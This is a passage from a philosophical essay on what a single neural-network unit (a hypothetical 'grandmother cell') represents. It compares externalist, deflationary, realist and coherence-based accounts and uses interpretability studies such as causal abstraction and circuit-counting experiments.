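In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend *externalism* about AI, the view that content depends largely on a system's environment, its history and the people who use it. They compare content to the value of a banknote, which comes from what people do with the note and can't be discovered by examining its threads or atoms. On this view, a unit *U* would represent *X* if *U* is connected to *X* in the right way through the system's environment, history and community.

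Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program that turns people's financial and social media records into credit scores. When a woman called Lucie gets a low score, she points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that no particular point in the network means anything. Cappelen and Dever instead explain what the final score means. They draw on Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which somebody first attaches a name to a person and other speakers then pass it on. We can refer to Napoleon because our use of his name goes back to him through such a chain, even if much of what we believe about him is false. Similarly, the program's score can be about creditworthiness because of its causal history, which includes training on scores given by human assessors.

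Externalism makes it easy to say that G is mistaken. Suppose G responds to a property S, such as a certain combination of spectacle frames, hairline and shadow, found in most pictures of the grandmother and many of her sister. An externalist can say that G is wrong about who is there when it responds to a picture of the sister, because the family trained the system on pictures labelled with the grandmother's name and use it to recognise her. If we looked only at G's calculations, we might say instead that G detects S and is always right. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about images that people alter slightly to fool a stop sign detector. We can call the result a *misclassification* only if we already accept that the system is about stop signs.

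This is harder to apply to a single unit than to an output. The family has given the spoken word "grandmother" a use, but not G, which they have never heard of. Cappelen and Dever leave the contents of internal states mostly for later work. They also bring interpreters back in, by proposing to choose the externalist theory that gives interpreters the most knowledge. What G represents would still be a fact about its surroundings, but which surroundings count would depend partly on what we want from content.

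### Three levels and their experiments

These theories differ about G partly because their standards for representation differ. Baker and colleagues sort these standards into three levels, which are unrelated to Marr's levels. Baker and colleagues don't rank them, because each suits different research. Each level requires a different experiment on G.

| Level | What G must do | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
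| 1. Information | Carry information about the grandmother | Record G while the system sees new pictures of her, her sister and strangers, with and without glasses |
| 2. Usable | Carry information that would help the system, in a form it could use | Train a simple decoder on G's activity and test it on new pictures |
| 3. Used | Influence what the system does | Silence G and test recognition of each woman; then activate G when neither is present |

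By the standard of Level 1, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. G's record probably already meets this standard for "grandmother", though the experimenter should check that G isn't just responding to the glasses. But G also meets it for "grandmother or her sister", and nothing at this level counts as misrepresentation.

Level 2 adds a task, which makes error possible. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues imagine that the outlets produce the same activity in the brain's fusiform face area as real faces do. At Level 1, the area would represent "face or outlet". If we assume that its task is to find other people, it represents faces and misrepresents the outlets as faces. For G, the decoder might reveal a difference in activity that the original count of firings missed. Suppose G's activity is usually about 2 for the grandmother and 1 for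 her sister, and the experimenter counted anything above 0.5 as firing. A later unit with a threshold of 1.5 could then distinguish the two women using only G's activity.

Even if an experimenter could decode a property from a neuron's activity, that wouldn't show that any later unit does so. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between whether a simple probe can read a property from the model's activities and whether the model uses it. Probing alone can't show whether the model uses the property. Level 2 conclusions also depend on which task and decoder the experimenter chose.

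Level 3 needs interventions, or at least behaviour that reveals what the system uses. Stimulating the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it can impair face recognition while leaving other visual abilities intact. It would favour the narrower label if silencing G made the system worse at recognising the grandmother but not her sister, or if activating G made the system report the grandmother and not her sister. The experimenter could make the test stricter with causal abstraction, which matches interventions on the network with interventions on a simpler labelled model.

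She should also look at what the system did on the ten trials with the sister. If it called her "grandmother" on the six trials when G fired and named her correctly on the other four, G's firing probably misled it. If it named her correctly on all ten, nothing in its behaviour suggests a mistake.

Even successful interventions can leave the content unclear. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents. Some experiments suggest that frogs respond to cardboard cutouts with roughly the shape and movement of a worm as they do to prey. This is some evidence that the frog uses only features that worms and cutouts share. But it doesn't settle whether the activity represents "small moving thing" or "prey", because cardboard could also trigger a state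 that represents prey.

### Revision as correction

On any of these theories, a new label for G can correct an error about the unit. Suppose the experimenter calls G a grandmother cell and later finds training records showing that the trainers gave pictures of both women the same name, "family". If selected function fixes content, her label was too narrow from the start, and the six firings at the sister were never mistakes. Neither G nor the scores in her tables have changed. Her old label would have been false even though it might have predicted G's behaviour quite well in a house that the sister seldom visited.

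Sometimes the content itself changes. Baker and colleagues mention a brain region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and that, in people who can read, came to handle written words. Engineers also retrain networks for new tasks, and if they retrained G's network to recognise only the sister, "grandmother" could stop being the right label without having been wrong before. A researcher who revises a label therefore needs to know whether the unit's content has changed or she has just learned more about it.

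She also needs to know which theory she is relying on. The training records might support "grandmother", while the only later stage that uses G, the lock on the door, uses it as a signal for "family". More recordings wouldn't settle this, because the two theories differ over which facts determine content and may not differ over what the facts are. If she changes the label because she has switched from asking what training made G for to asking what the lock does with it, she hasn't found a mistake in her earlier answer.

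## The view that content is assigned to serve an explanation

Some philosophers think an interpreter assigns a content to a state in order to explain something about the system. Different explanations can require different contents, so these philosophers consider a change of question a good reason to change a label.

### Egan's theory and gloss

Frances Egan has worked out this view in the most detail. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, divides what scientists say about a mechanism into two parts. The *theory proper* specifies the mathematical function the mechanism computes and the algorithm, internal structures and processes that compute it. It also includes the facts about the mechanism's normal environment that make the function useful. The *intentional gloss* is the description scientists add of what the structures represent in the world, such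 as edges or grandmothers. Egan argues that the theory proper alone explains why the mechanism succeeds and why it sometimes fails. The gloss connects that explanation to the ability we wanted to understand, such as seeing or recognising people.

Egan's main example is Marr's filter for finding sharp changes in brightness. It would compute the same function in an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently. In our world, sharp changes that appear at several scales usually coincide with physical boundaries, and she counts this fact as part of the theory proper. Marr called the structure that the filter produces EDGE, but the theory would have made the same predictions if he had called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17".

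Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, adds an example about reaching. According to a model by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's position to work out how the hand must move. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can do the same subtraction. If the ship is at (3, 1) and the treasure at (5, 4), he must travel (2, 3), and the same numbers could describe a hand and its target. Egan calls the numbers the *mathematical content* of the mechanism and considers them essential, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different mechanism. The ships or hands they represent are *cognitive content*, which can change while the mechanism stays the same.

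A theory proper of G would therefore cover which inputs G adds up, how it weights them, and where its output goes. It would also include the fact that G usually fires in this household when the grandmother is present. The word "grandmother" summarises these facts for people who want to know how the system recognises her.

Egan's account allows for error. In poor light, Marr's filter may produce EDGE in response to a shadow. The filter has still computed its usual function correctly, and we call the result a mistake only because we interpret EDGE as representing edges. Similarly, G's firing at the sister is a mistake relative to the task of recognising the grandmother. This won't satisfy someone who thinks the mistake must exist whether or not anyone interprets the system.

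The account also offers a way to resolve the long dispute about what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarizes Egan's 2025 book. In the comments, she points out that flies, frog food and small dark moving things all correlate with the frog's internal state, and she matches each to a different question.

| What the scientist wants to explain | Suitable label |
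|---|---|
| The frog's role in its ecological niche | Fly |
| How the process helps the frog survive | Food |
| How the prey-catching mechanism works | Small dark moving thing |

The same choice arises for neurons in current experiments. Geerse, in *Semanticizing the brain*, discusses cells in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of animals that had learned to fear a place or a signal. The cells became highly active only after the animal had received a shock there. They seemed to receive input from neurons that respond to features of the surroundings, such as a chessboard pattern, and to send output to cells in the amygdala that ultimately make the animal freeze. Geerse lists "shock", "pain", "threat", the chessboard pattern and "something that calls for freezing" as possible labels. Someone asking which surroundings activate the cells will probably prefer "chessboard", while someone asking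 why the animal freezes will prefer "threat".

### Marr's remark about the grandmother cell

Marr wrote in *Vision* that finding a grandmother cell would tell us that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how a brain could build one from the outputs of the cells already known. To explain how, we would need an algorithm. Recordings might show that the cell responds to the grandmother with and without her hat, but not which lines and colours its inputs detect, or how they give the same result when she turns her head. To explain why, we would need an account of what the system gains from having the cell. Perhaps it is easier to attach a name to a single signal than to a pattern across thousands of cells.

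To say that a system recognises the grandmother because it contains a unit that recognises her is like explaining a chess move by a picture of the board in the player's head. This fits Egan's view that a label such as "grandmother" belongs to the description of what we want explained. (Konorski's pyramids were at least an attempt to explain how.)

But a label can help before the explanation exists. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* describes content as a placeholder in an unfinished theory. A vision researcher who says that some unknown structure represents edges has an idea of what to look for. Similarly, someone who has found a grandmother cell knows where to start tracing connections.

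### Does interpretation stop at the gloss?

A reader of Egan's summary objected that a scientist who speaks of a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog, so there is no neutral theory to put a gloss on. Egan replied that we can use such terms to describe what we want to explain without using them in the explanation. She seems right, since we can ask why a vending machine cheats its customers and get an answer about a worn spring. But our question also led us to look at the spring rather than the paint, so Egan's theory proper depends on our interests too, even though it doesn't mention what anything represents.

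Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, raises a harder problem, using a gate whose output is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If we read "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, the gate computes OR. If we read "low" as 1 and "high" as 0, its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Shagrir describes one situation in which only the OR reading explains how a system moves, and another in which only the AND reading does. The choice of mathematical content then seems to depend on what we want to explain, as does the choice between "fly" and "food".

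Egan now accepts something close to this. In the summary of her book, she sees little point in asking whether a mechanism's states *really* represent particular vectors, and she justifies all attributions of content on practical grounds. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that mathematical content is essential. On her current view, only the physical organisation, meaning which states cause which, doesn't depend on interpretation. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call her realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". One reason for unease is that the experimenter decided what counted as firing in unit G when she chose a threshold.

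Other critics think Egan gives worldly content too small a role. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts her distinction between mathematical and cognitive content but denies that cognitive content is only a gloss. Egan replies that a theory with its own technical concepts must at some point "double back" and be shown to have answered the everyday question, and that representational content is used to show this.

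### Cummins and Dennett

Egan takes her view of computation from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who proposed an *interpretational semantics* in 1989. On an adding machine, pressing the buttons for 2 and 3 causes the display to show 5. The machine adds because we can map its physical states to numbers so that the buttons pressed map to two numbers and the resulting display maps to their sum. For Cummins, a state represents a number just by corresponding to it under such a mapping.

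Cummins is more realist than Egan about the role of content in explanation. If we described the buttons and lights without mentioning numbers, we wouldn't have explained how the machine adds, so the interpretation is part of the explanation. Whether a particular mapping works is also a fact about the machine, although Egan warns that mappings are easy to find. For example, the same machine multiplies if we replace each number *n* with 2ⁿ, so that the buttons for 2 and 3 stand for 4 and 8, and the display of 5 stands for 32. Both readings work, and we choose between them according to what we want to explain.

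In Daniel Dennett's account, someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a whole system treats it as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would be reasonable given those. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will protect its queen even if we know nothing about its program. Dennett holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all it takes for a system to have beliefs.

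This can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett answered that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, even if the description has exceptions. We can apply this test to G. A list of whether G fired on each of the 100 inputs takes 100 bits. We could instead give a label and list the inputs on which G did not behave as the label predicts. Each input on that list takes 7 bits to identify, since 7 bits can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 inputs.

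| Label | Silent when it should fire | Fires when it should be silent | Bits needed for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 3 | 8 | 11 × 7 = 77 |
| Older woman with glasses | 23 | 8 | 31 × 7 = 217 |
| Grandmother or her sister | 7 | 2 | 9 × 7 = 63 |

If we ignore the few bits needed to state the label, "grandmother" and "grandmother or her sister" both shorten the description, while "older woman with glasses" lengthens it. The first two labels therefore both pick out real patterns. Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right, with no further fact to decide between them.

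Dennett is more of a realist than Egan because he thought that someone who knew every physical detail but never took the intentional stance would miss something real, whereas Egan thinks her theory proper could explain the system's success without it. However, the intentional stance supports the claim "the system thinks Gran is here" more directly than it supports any label for a single unit. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) lists both philosophers among those who treat neural representations as useful fictions. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) presents Egan's view as an alternative to both fictionalism and realism. That seems fairer, since Egan doesn't claim that it is false to say a structure represents an edge.

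### Three questions about unit G

If the experimenter wants to predict when G will fire, she should choose "grandmother or her sister", which is wrong on 9 of her 100 inputs, over "grandmother", which is wrong on 11.

Suppose the system called the sister "Gran" on the six trials when G fired in response to her, and the experimenter wants to know why. If the experimenter labels G "grandmother or her sister", then G fired correctly, and the mistake must have arisen later, when something turned "one of these two women" into "Gran". But if G triggers the word "Gran" directly, there is no later step, and "grandmother" gives the better explanation: a state that stood for the grandmother was active when she was absent. If instead a later unit normally distinguishes the women by their hair, and that unit failed on these six trials, the broader label explains the mistake better. To explain why G responds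 to both of these women in particular, the experimenter would need another description, perhaps in terms of spectacle frames and hairlines.

Finally, suppose the family wants the system to forget the grandmother. To decide what to remove, the experimenter silences G and counts how often the system identifies each person correctly.

| Input | Correct with G working | Correct with G silenced |
|---|---|---|
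| 10 pictures of the grandmother | 9 | 1 |
| 10 showings of her written name | 10 | 9 |
| 10 pictures of her sister | 4 | 9 |

The system can hardly recognise the grandmother's face any more, but it still recognises her name. G fired on 8 of the 10 showings of the name, yet the system doesn't need it to read them. The best label for this purpose is "the grandmother's face", because it warns the experimenter that she still has to find whatever handles the name. If she relied on "grandmother", she would stop too early. (The system also does better with the sister, since G no longer makes it say "Gran".)

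A realist can accept all of this. The three labels could describe three different things about G: when it fires, what its firing leads the system to output, and what the system can't do without it. Perhaps only one label states what G represents, and the other two are merely useful. Defenders of Egan's view need another argument to show that content itself depends on explanatory aims.

### The argument from content multiplicity

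Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, offer a view that starts from what neuroscientists do. They use the term *content multiplicity* for cases where one vehicle has several distinct contents, like the drawing that we can see as a duck or a rabbit.

Hacohen and Vishne's main example is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched flashing red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, most of which responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and the monkey's choice. Across the population, though, motion and colour each corresponded to a direction in the space of activities, and the two directions were roughly at right angles. The researchers could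 find both kinds of information in the same trials, even though the monkey needed only one. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that one population state represented both motion and colour.

They illustrate how this works with two neurons. If *X* is motion and *Y* is colour, the neurons' activities are

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y* and *n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*.

If *X* is 4 and *Y* is 2, the activities are 3 and 1, and we can recover *X* from their sum and *Y* from their difference. Hacohen and Vishne think population studies of this kind are becoming normal in neuroscience. They suggest in a footnote that single neurons also show content multiplicity, and cite work on cells in the visual cortex whose responses carry information about both the angle and the contrast of a line.

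Their argument then runs as follows.

1. Neuroscientists regularly assign several contents to one state.
2. Representation is exclusive, so that to represent red is to represent *only* red. A state that means "red" is wrong about a green dot moving left, but a state that means "red or moving left" is right about it.
3. One state can therefore have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two functions. In the same way, someone can be legally married to one person in one country and to another person in another.
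4. Nature may supply both functions, but nothing in nature selects one of them and sets the other aside.
5. Researchers do this when they focus on one function. The contents therefore depend partly on the researchers.

The last step does not follow. If a man is married to Ann under the law of one country and to Beth under the law of another, both facts hold at the same time, whether or not anyone considers the countries separately. Hacohen and Vishne ask what would happen if the countries united. He might then be married to neither woman, but only because the law would have changed. Two functions that coexist in a brain have not merged. A state can represent colour relative to one function and, at the same time, motion relative to the other, regardless of which fact researchers choose to report.

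A simpler possible answer is that the monkey experiment involves two vehicles. A weather station with one dial for temperature and another for pressure has two contents, and nobody has to choose between them. Hacohen and Vishne insist that the vehicle is the whole population, because single neurons alone carry neither content. Yet they also say that the population can misrepresent one feature while representing the other correctly. This is easy to understand if the population's position along the colour direction is one vehicle and its position along the motion direction is another. Mante's team also presented the results this way, reporting both contents for the same trials.

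G has only one activity value, so the answer about two vehicles does not apply to it. But G could still have two contents relative to two uses, such as the announcement and the door lock. This would be a problem for a localist who claims that G codes for only one thing, but not for a realist who allows G more than one content.

### A realist reply from face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends realism while accepting Egan's condition that content belongs to the theory proper only if it is both essential and naturalistic. Content is *essential* if scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another and a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. It is *naturalistic* if facts about the system, rather than the researchers' convenience, determine it.

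Heemskerk's case study is a 2017 experiment on face cells in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and used the landmarks' positions to calculate 25 dimensions of "shape". The most important one combined hairline, face width and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions described "appearance", such as the texture and colour of the skin, so each face was represented by 50 numbers. A typical cell's response depended on about six of these dimensions and approximated a *dot product*: the cell in effect multiplied each number by a weight specific to that cell and added the results. From the responses of about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct the face that a monkey was seeing with high accuracy.

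A cell like this can look like a grandmother cell without being one. Suppose faces vary along only two dimensions, and a cell gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. It responds equally to the faces (2, 3) and (2, −5), however different the two people look. If only one face in an experiment has a high value on the first dimension, the cell will seem selective for that person.

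Heemskerk argues that content is essential here because some cells mostly encode shape and others mostly encode appearance, but both kinds compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao had to distinguish them by content. But a cell with weights (1, 0) responds to the face (2, 3) with 2, and a cell with weights (0, 1) responds to it with 3. Egan can say that the cells compute different functions, since their outputs differ for the same input. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and objects that no mathematical principle explains why the cells have these weights, which make sense only in relation to the features of real faces. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about the environment, and she can count the first number's correspondence to the hairline as one of them. The case study therefore doesn't clearly show that content is essential.

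Heemskerk's argument that content is naturalistic is more promising. It limits content to what earlier stages of the system can detect and later stages can decode. For example, the philosophers' invented colour "grue" here means green if seen before 2040 and blue if seen afterwards. A system that can't keep track of the date can't represent grue, however well its activity has matched grue things so far. Or suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the cells that receive its signal treat every rate above 50 as 50. A researcher could use recordings to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not, so the content would not include the difference.

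These limits rule out many labels regardless of anyone's interests. But Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers can decode, and that someone still has to test whether the monkey's brain decodes it too.

The limits also make it harder to explain mistakes. If no later stage responds differently to G's firing at the sister and its firing at the grandmother, the limits support the reading "grandmother or her sister", and the six firings at the sister are correct again. To count them as mistakes, a realist would have to add something else, such as what training selected G to do.

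Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't extend to the label "grandmother". Heemskerk requires scientists to define contents in precise technical terms and concedes that "face" is only a gloss in this study, because Chang and Tsao never defined it. "Grandmother" would also be only a gloss. A certain combination of hairline and eye height might be a genuine content, but Heemskerk and Egan largely agree that the labels people usually give to grandmother cells are glosses.

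### Does anything go?

Egan denies that an interpreter can assign whatever content she likes, even if contents depend on her aims. We would be justified in interpreting a system's states as representing the Dow Jones share index only if those states followed the index, and short of a miracle they would follow it only if share prices causally influenced them. Similarly, G fired only at older women and the grandmother's name, so "teapot" would fail as an answer to all three of the experimenter's questions. She chooses the question, but G's behaviour and connections determine how well each label works as an answer.

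Convenience can still matter within those limits. Egan imagines a visual mechanism that tracks edges on Earth, and an identical one that tracks shadows on another planet because light behaves differently there. A publisher wants to sell the same textbook on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Sales on Earth collapse because readers need an appendix to translate edgedows back into edges. Both "edge" and "edgedow" fit the mechanism on Earth, and readers there have good reason to prefer "edge", but they couldn't have chosen "shadow" because it doesn't fit.

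An interpreter who holds this view can replace a label because it no longer serves her purpose, without deciding that it was false. When the experimenter switches from predicting G's firing to removing the grandmother from the system, she replaces "grandmother or her sister" with "the grandmother's face", though the old label still predicts G's firing just as well. A label can also stop being useful while the experimenter's purpose stays the same. If the grandmother gets contact lenses and G stops firing at her, "grandmother" becomes useless for prediction. Someone who thinks training determines content could keep the label and say that G has started to fail, but Egan's interpreter has no reason to keep it for prediction. If she works out exactly which spectacle frames and hairlines make G fire, she may not need a label to predict its firing.

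## How far the labels of other neurons limit the label of one

G's label has to fit the labels of the units connected to it. If the units that drive G respond to hairlines and spectacle frames, G could stand for a person but hardly for a smell. *Intra-level coherence* is the requirement that labels at one level of description fit together. Each label should follow from the labels of the unit's inputs and make sense of what the unit drives. Realists and followers of Egan can both accept this requirement and still disagree about whether it leaves one acceptable set of labels or many.

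### Interpreting a whole text

In the 1980s the philosopher John Haugeland compared interpreting a computer's symbols to breaking a code. A code-breaker has to assign meanings to all the symbols, because she can't check one on its own. Her assignment is good if the text as a whole then makes sense.

A longer text narrows the options further. Suppose a sender encodes an English message by shuffling the alphabet, which can be done in 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways. A three-letter message could equally well be "cat", "dog" or "hen". But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated in 1949 that about 30 letters are usually enough to leave a single readable solution. A large network might likewise leave only one sensible label for each unit. The code-breaker knows that the message is in English, though, while an interpreter may have no comparable knowledge of what a network's units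 are about.

W. V. Quine thought that even unlimited text would not settle what a word means. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but he would first have to translate the speakers' word for "same". If he translates it as "part of the same animal as", their answers also fit "rabbit part". Quine concluded that the linguist can keep an odd translation of one word by changing other translations to compensate, and that no further fact makes one of the resulting translations the right one.

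Donald Davidson agreed that we can only interpret a speaker's words and beliefs together. He advised interpreters to choose an interpretation under which the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Several interpretations might do this equally well, but he thought this no more worrying than being able to measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That comparison is reassuring only if the interpretations differ in notation alone. Two labels seem to differ in more than notation if G made a mistake under one but not under the other.

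### Two places for one mistake

In the earlier case, the system calls the sister "Gran" all six times G fires in response to her. If G drives a separate naming unit, where the mistake occurs depends on G's label.

| Label for G | What the connection to the naming unit does | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | Says "Gran" if the grandmother is there | In G, which fired at the wrong woman |
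| Grandmother or her sister | Says "Gran" if either woman is there | In the naming step, which jumped to a conclusion |

Both labels are coherent. Under the first, the system has an unreliable detector and a sensible rule for using it, while under the second it has a better detector and a hasty rule. As in Quine's example, we can change the label of one part if we also change our account of another.

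Suppose unit H, the sister detector from the discussion of training, fires at all ten pictures of the sister and at nothing else, and blocks the naming unit whenever it fires. The system then outputs "Gran" only if G fires and H doesn't.

This arrangement makes sense under the broader label. G narrows the options to two women, H rules out one of them, and the naming unit names the other, all without error. Under the label "grandmother", six of G's responses are still errors, and H serves only to keep them from reaching the output. If G responded only to the grandmother, H would have no function.

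This favours "grandmother or her sister" but doesn't prove it. A spelling checker is useful only because typists make mistakes, and its usefulness doesn't show that they meant to type what they did. Similarly, someone could defend "grandmother" as G's label by relabelling H as "G is wrong". But four of H's ten firings are at pictures of the sister where G correctly stays silent, so the new label would be wrong for those four. We can keep one label here by changing another, but doing so introduces errors, which tend to increase as we add units.

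### Intervening and translating

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise way to test whether a set of labels fits a network's workings. They start with a detailed causal model *N*, whose variables are the activities of the units, and a simpler model *M*, whose variables can have meanings such as "one of the two women is there". An *intervention* sets some variables to chosen values regardless of their usual causes. A function τ translates states of *N* into states of *M*, and a function ω translates interventions on *N* into interventions on *M*. The simpler model matches the network if

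τ(Run(*N*, *i*)) = Run(*M*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers, where Run gives the values that all the variables take after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the simpler model. This is the core of *causal abstraction*.

For example, the experimenter could show the network a teapot and force G to fire. In the simpler model, this means setting "one of the two women is there" to yes while "the sister is there" stays no. The model predicts that the network will output "Gran". If the network outputs nothing, the labels fail the test.

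Geiger and colleagues' own example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The simpler model has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and an output that compares the two.

Geiger and colleagues also construct a small network that this model matches. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs for the two shapes, two units in the next layer have the activities ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero if the shapes are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The variable "same shape" therefore corresponds to whether the two units have equal activities, and neither unit represents it alone. For networks that learned the task, they report that earlier work found no direct match with groups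 of units, but that rotating a layer was enough to reveal one.

This approach, like correlation, has trouble with mistakes. When G fires at the sister, τ translates its activity as "the grandmother is there", but a model with a reliable grandmother variable, run on the same picture, gives "the grandmother is not there", so the condition fails. A model that builds in G's response to the sister would meet the condition, but under that model G made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues accept that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate model. They suggest we might prefer one because it is simpler and predicts better, or because the larger system treats the deviation as an error and tends to correct it.

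Unit H as described so far doesn't provide that kind of correction, because it changes the output but not G. If H's firing also weakened the connections through which the sister's face excites G, the system would be pushing G towards firing only for the grandmother. We would then have a reason to call G's remaining responses to the sister mistakes.

### When every label can be reversed

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask only what the units between them represent. A very simple network shows why some such assumption is needed.

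Suppose unit C computes the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of units A and B, so it fires when exactly one of them fires. An interpreter knows that A indicates whether the person in the left-hand picture wears glasses, and that B does the same for the person in the right-hand picture. But she doesn't know whether each unit fires when the person wears glasses or when the person doesn't.

| A | B | C | If firing means "glasses" | If firing means "no glasses" |
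|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither person wears glasses | Both wear glasses |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only the left-hand person does | Only the right-hand person does |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Only the right-hand person does | Only the left-hand person does |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Both wear glasses | Neither does |

On both readings, C fires if exactly one person wears glasses. Negating the labels of both inputs leaves the rule for the output unchanged, because (1 − *a*) XOR (1 − *b*) = *a* XOR *b*. The two readings are therefore equally coherent, even though they imply opposite things about who is wearing glasses.

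Intervening on these units doesn't settle which reading is right, because forcing A to fire has the same effect on C under either reading. Knowing what C represents doesn't settle it either, though it would if C computed an ordinary "or". If C meant "at least one person wears glasses" and fired when A or B fired, then A and B couldn't both mean "no glasses". To choose between the readings, we can look at which pictures make A fire, but that is a relation between A and something outside the three units. Coherence can extend labels fixed this way from the inputs to the rest of the network, but it can't fix the first labels without one of the earlier theories about causes, training, use or explanatory purpose.

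*From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) distinguishes giving a system a *formal interpretation*, which assigns meanings to its parts in a coordinated way, from establishing whether the parts really *represent* those meanings. What *grounds* the representation, or makes the parts represent what they do, is a further question. Both readings of A and B are acceptable formal interpretations, but at most one is what the units really represent.

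Giunti and Garavaglia work out a formal interpretation for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They interpret each position in an internal list of numbers as a property, and the network's weights as instructions for keeping, replacing or combining properties. For example, a residual connection adds a module's output to the list that entered the module, and in their interpretation the sum takes its properties from the output rather than the original list. Addition is symmetrical, so this difference comes from the roles they assign to the two lists and can't be derived from the arithmetic alone. They leave open what would make such an assignment correct.

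### Counting the coherent interpretations

The XOR example has one well-defined ambiguity, which we can remove by looking at the inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how much ambiguity remains after that. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they did this in two ways.

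They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they tried to label every unit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1". They worked forwards from the inputs and accepted a label only if it agreed with the unit's activity and with the labels of the units that feed it. This is very nearly an automated test of intra-level coherence. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

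They then started instead with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied these units' activities on one input into the network as it processed another, and checked that the output changed as the formula required. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

| Search | What a candidate had to do | Number that passed |
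|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Compute XOR without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Labels for circuits | Agree with each unit's activity and with its inputs' labels | about 45,500 |
| Matches with two formulas | Give the right output after every swap of activities | 159 |

Méloux and colleagues deliberately ignored cases that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, so these numbers don't come from the reversal of labels described above. As they increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

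A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows where some of the extra interpretations come from and how coherence limits them. One unit in its first layer was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when only one was 1, and least active when both were 1. An interpreter can label it "not both" with a low cut-off or "neither" with a high one. Another unit in the same layer allowed the same two labels. This gives four combinations, but only the two in which the units have different labels appear in the list of 24 interpretations. If both units had the same label, later units could not distinguish all the cases. For example, two units labelled "not both" can't distinguish an input with no 1s from an input with one. The label of one unit therefore fixes the label of the other, although coherence doesn't determine which unit gets which label.

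A network with two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases to handle, so, like a three-letter coded message, it can be interpreted in many ways. There is some evidence that a network with more to compute would allow fewer interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. In that case they counted only circuits, not labels.

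### Several groups that do the same job

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for something similar in language models that others had trained. He was following up a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

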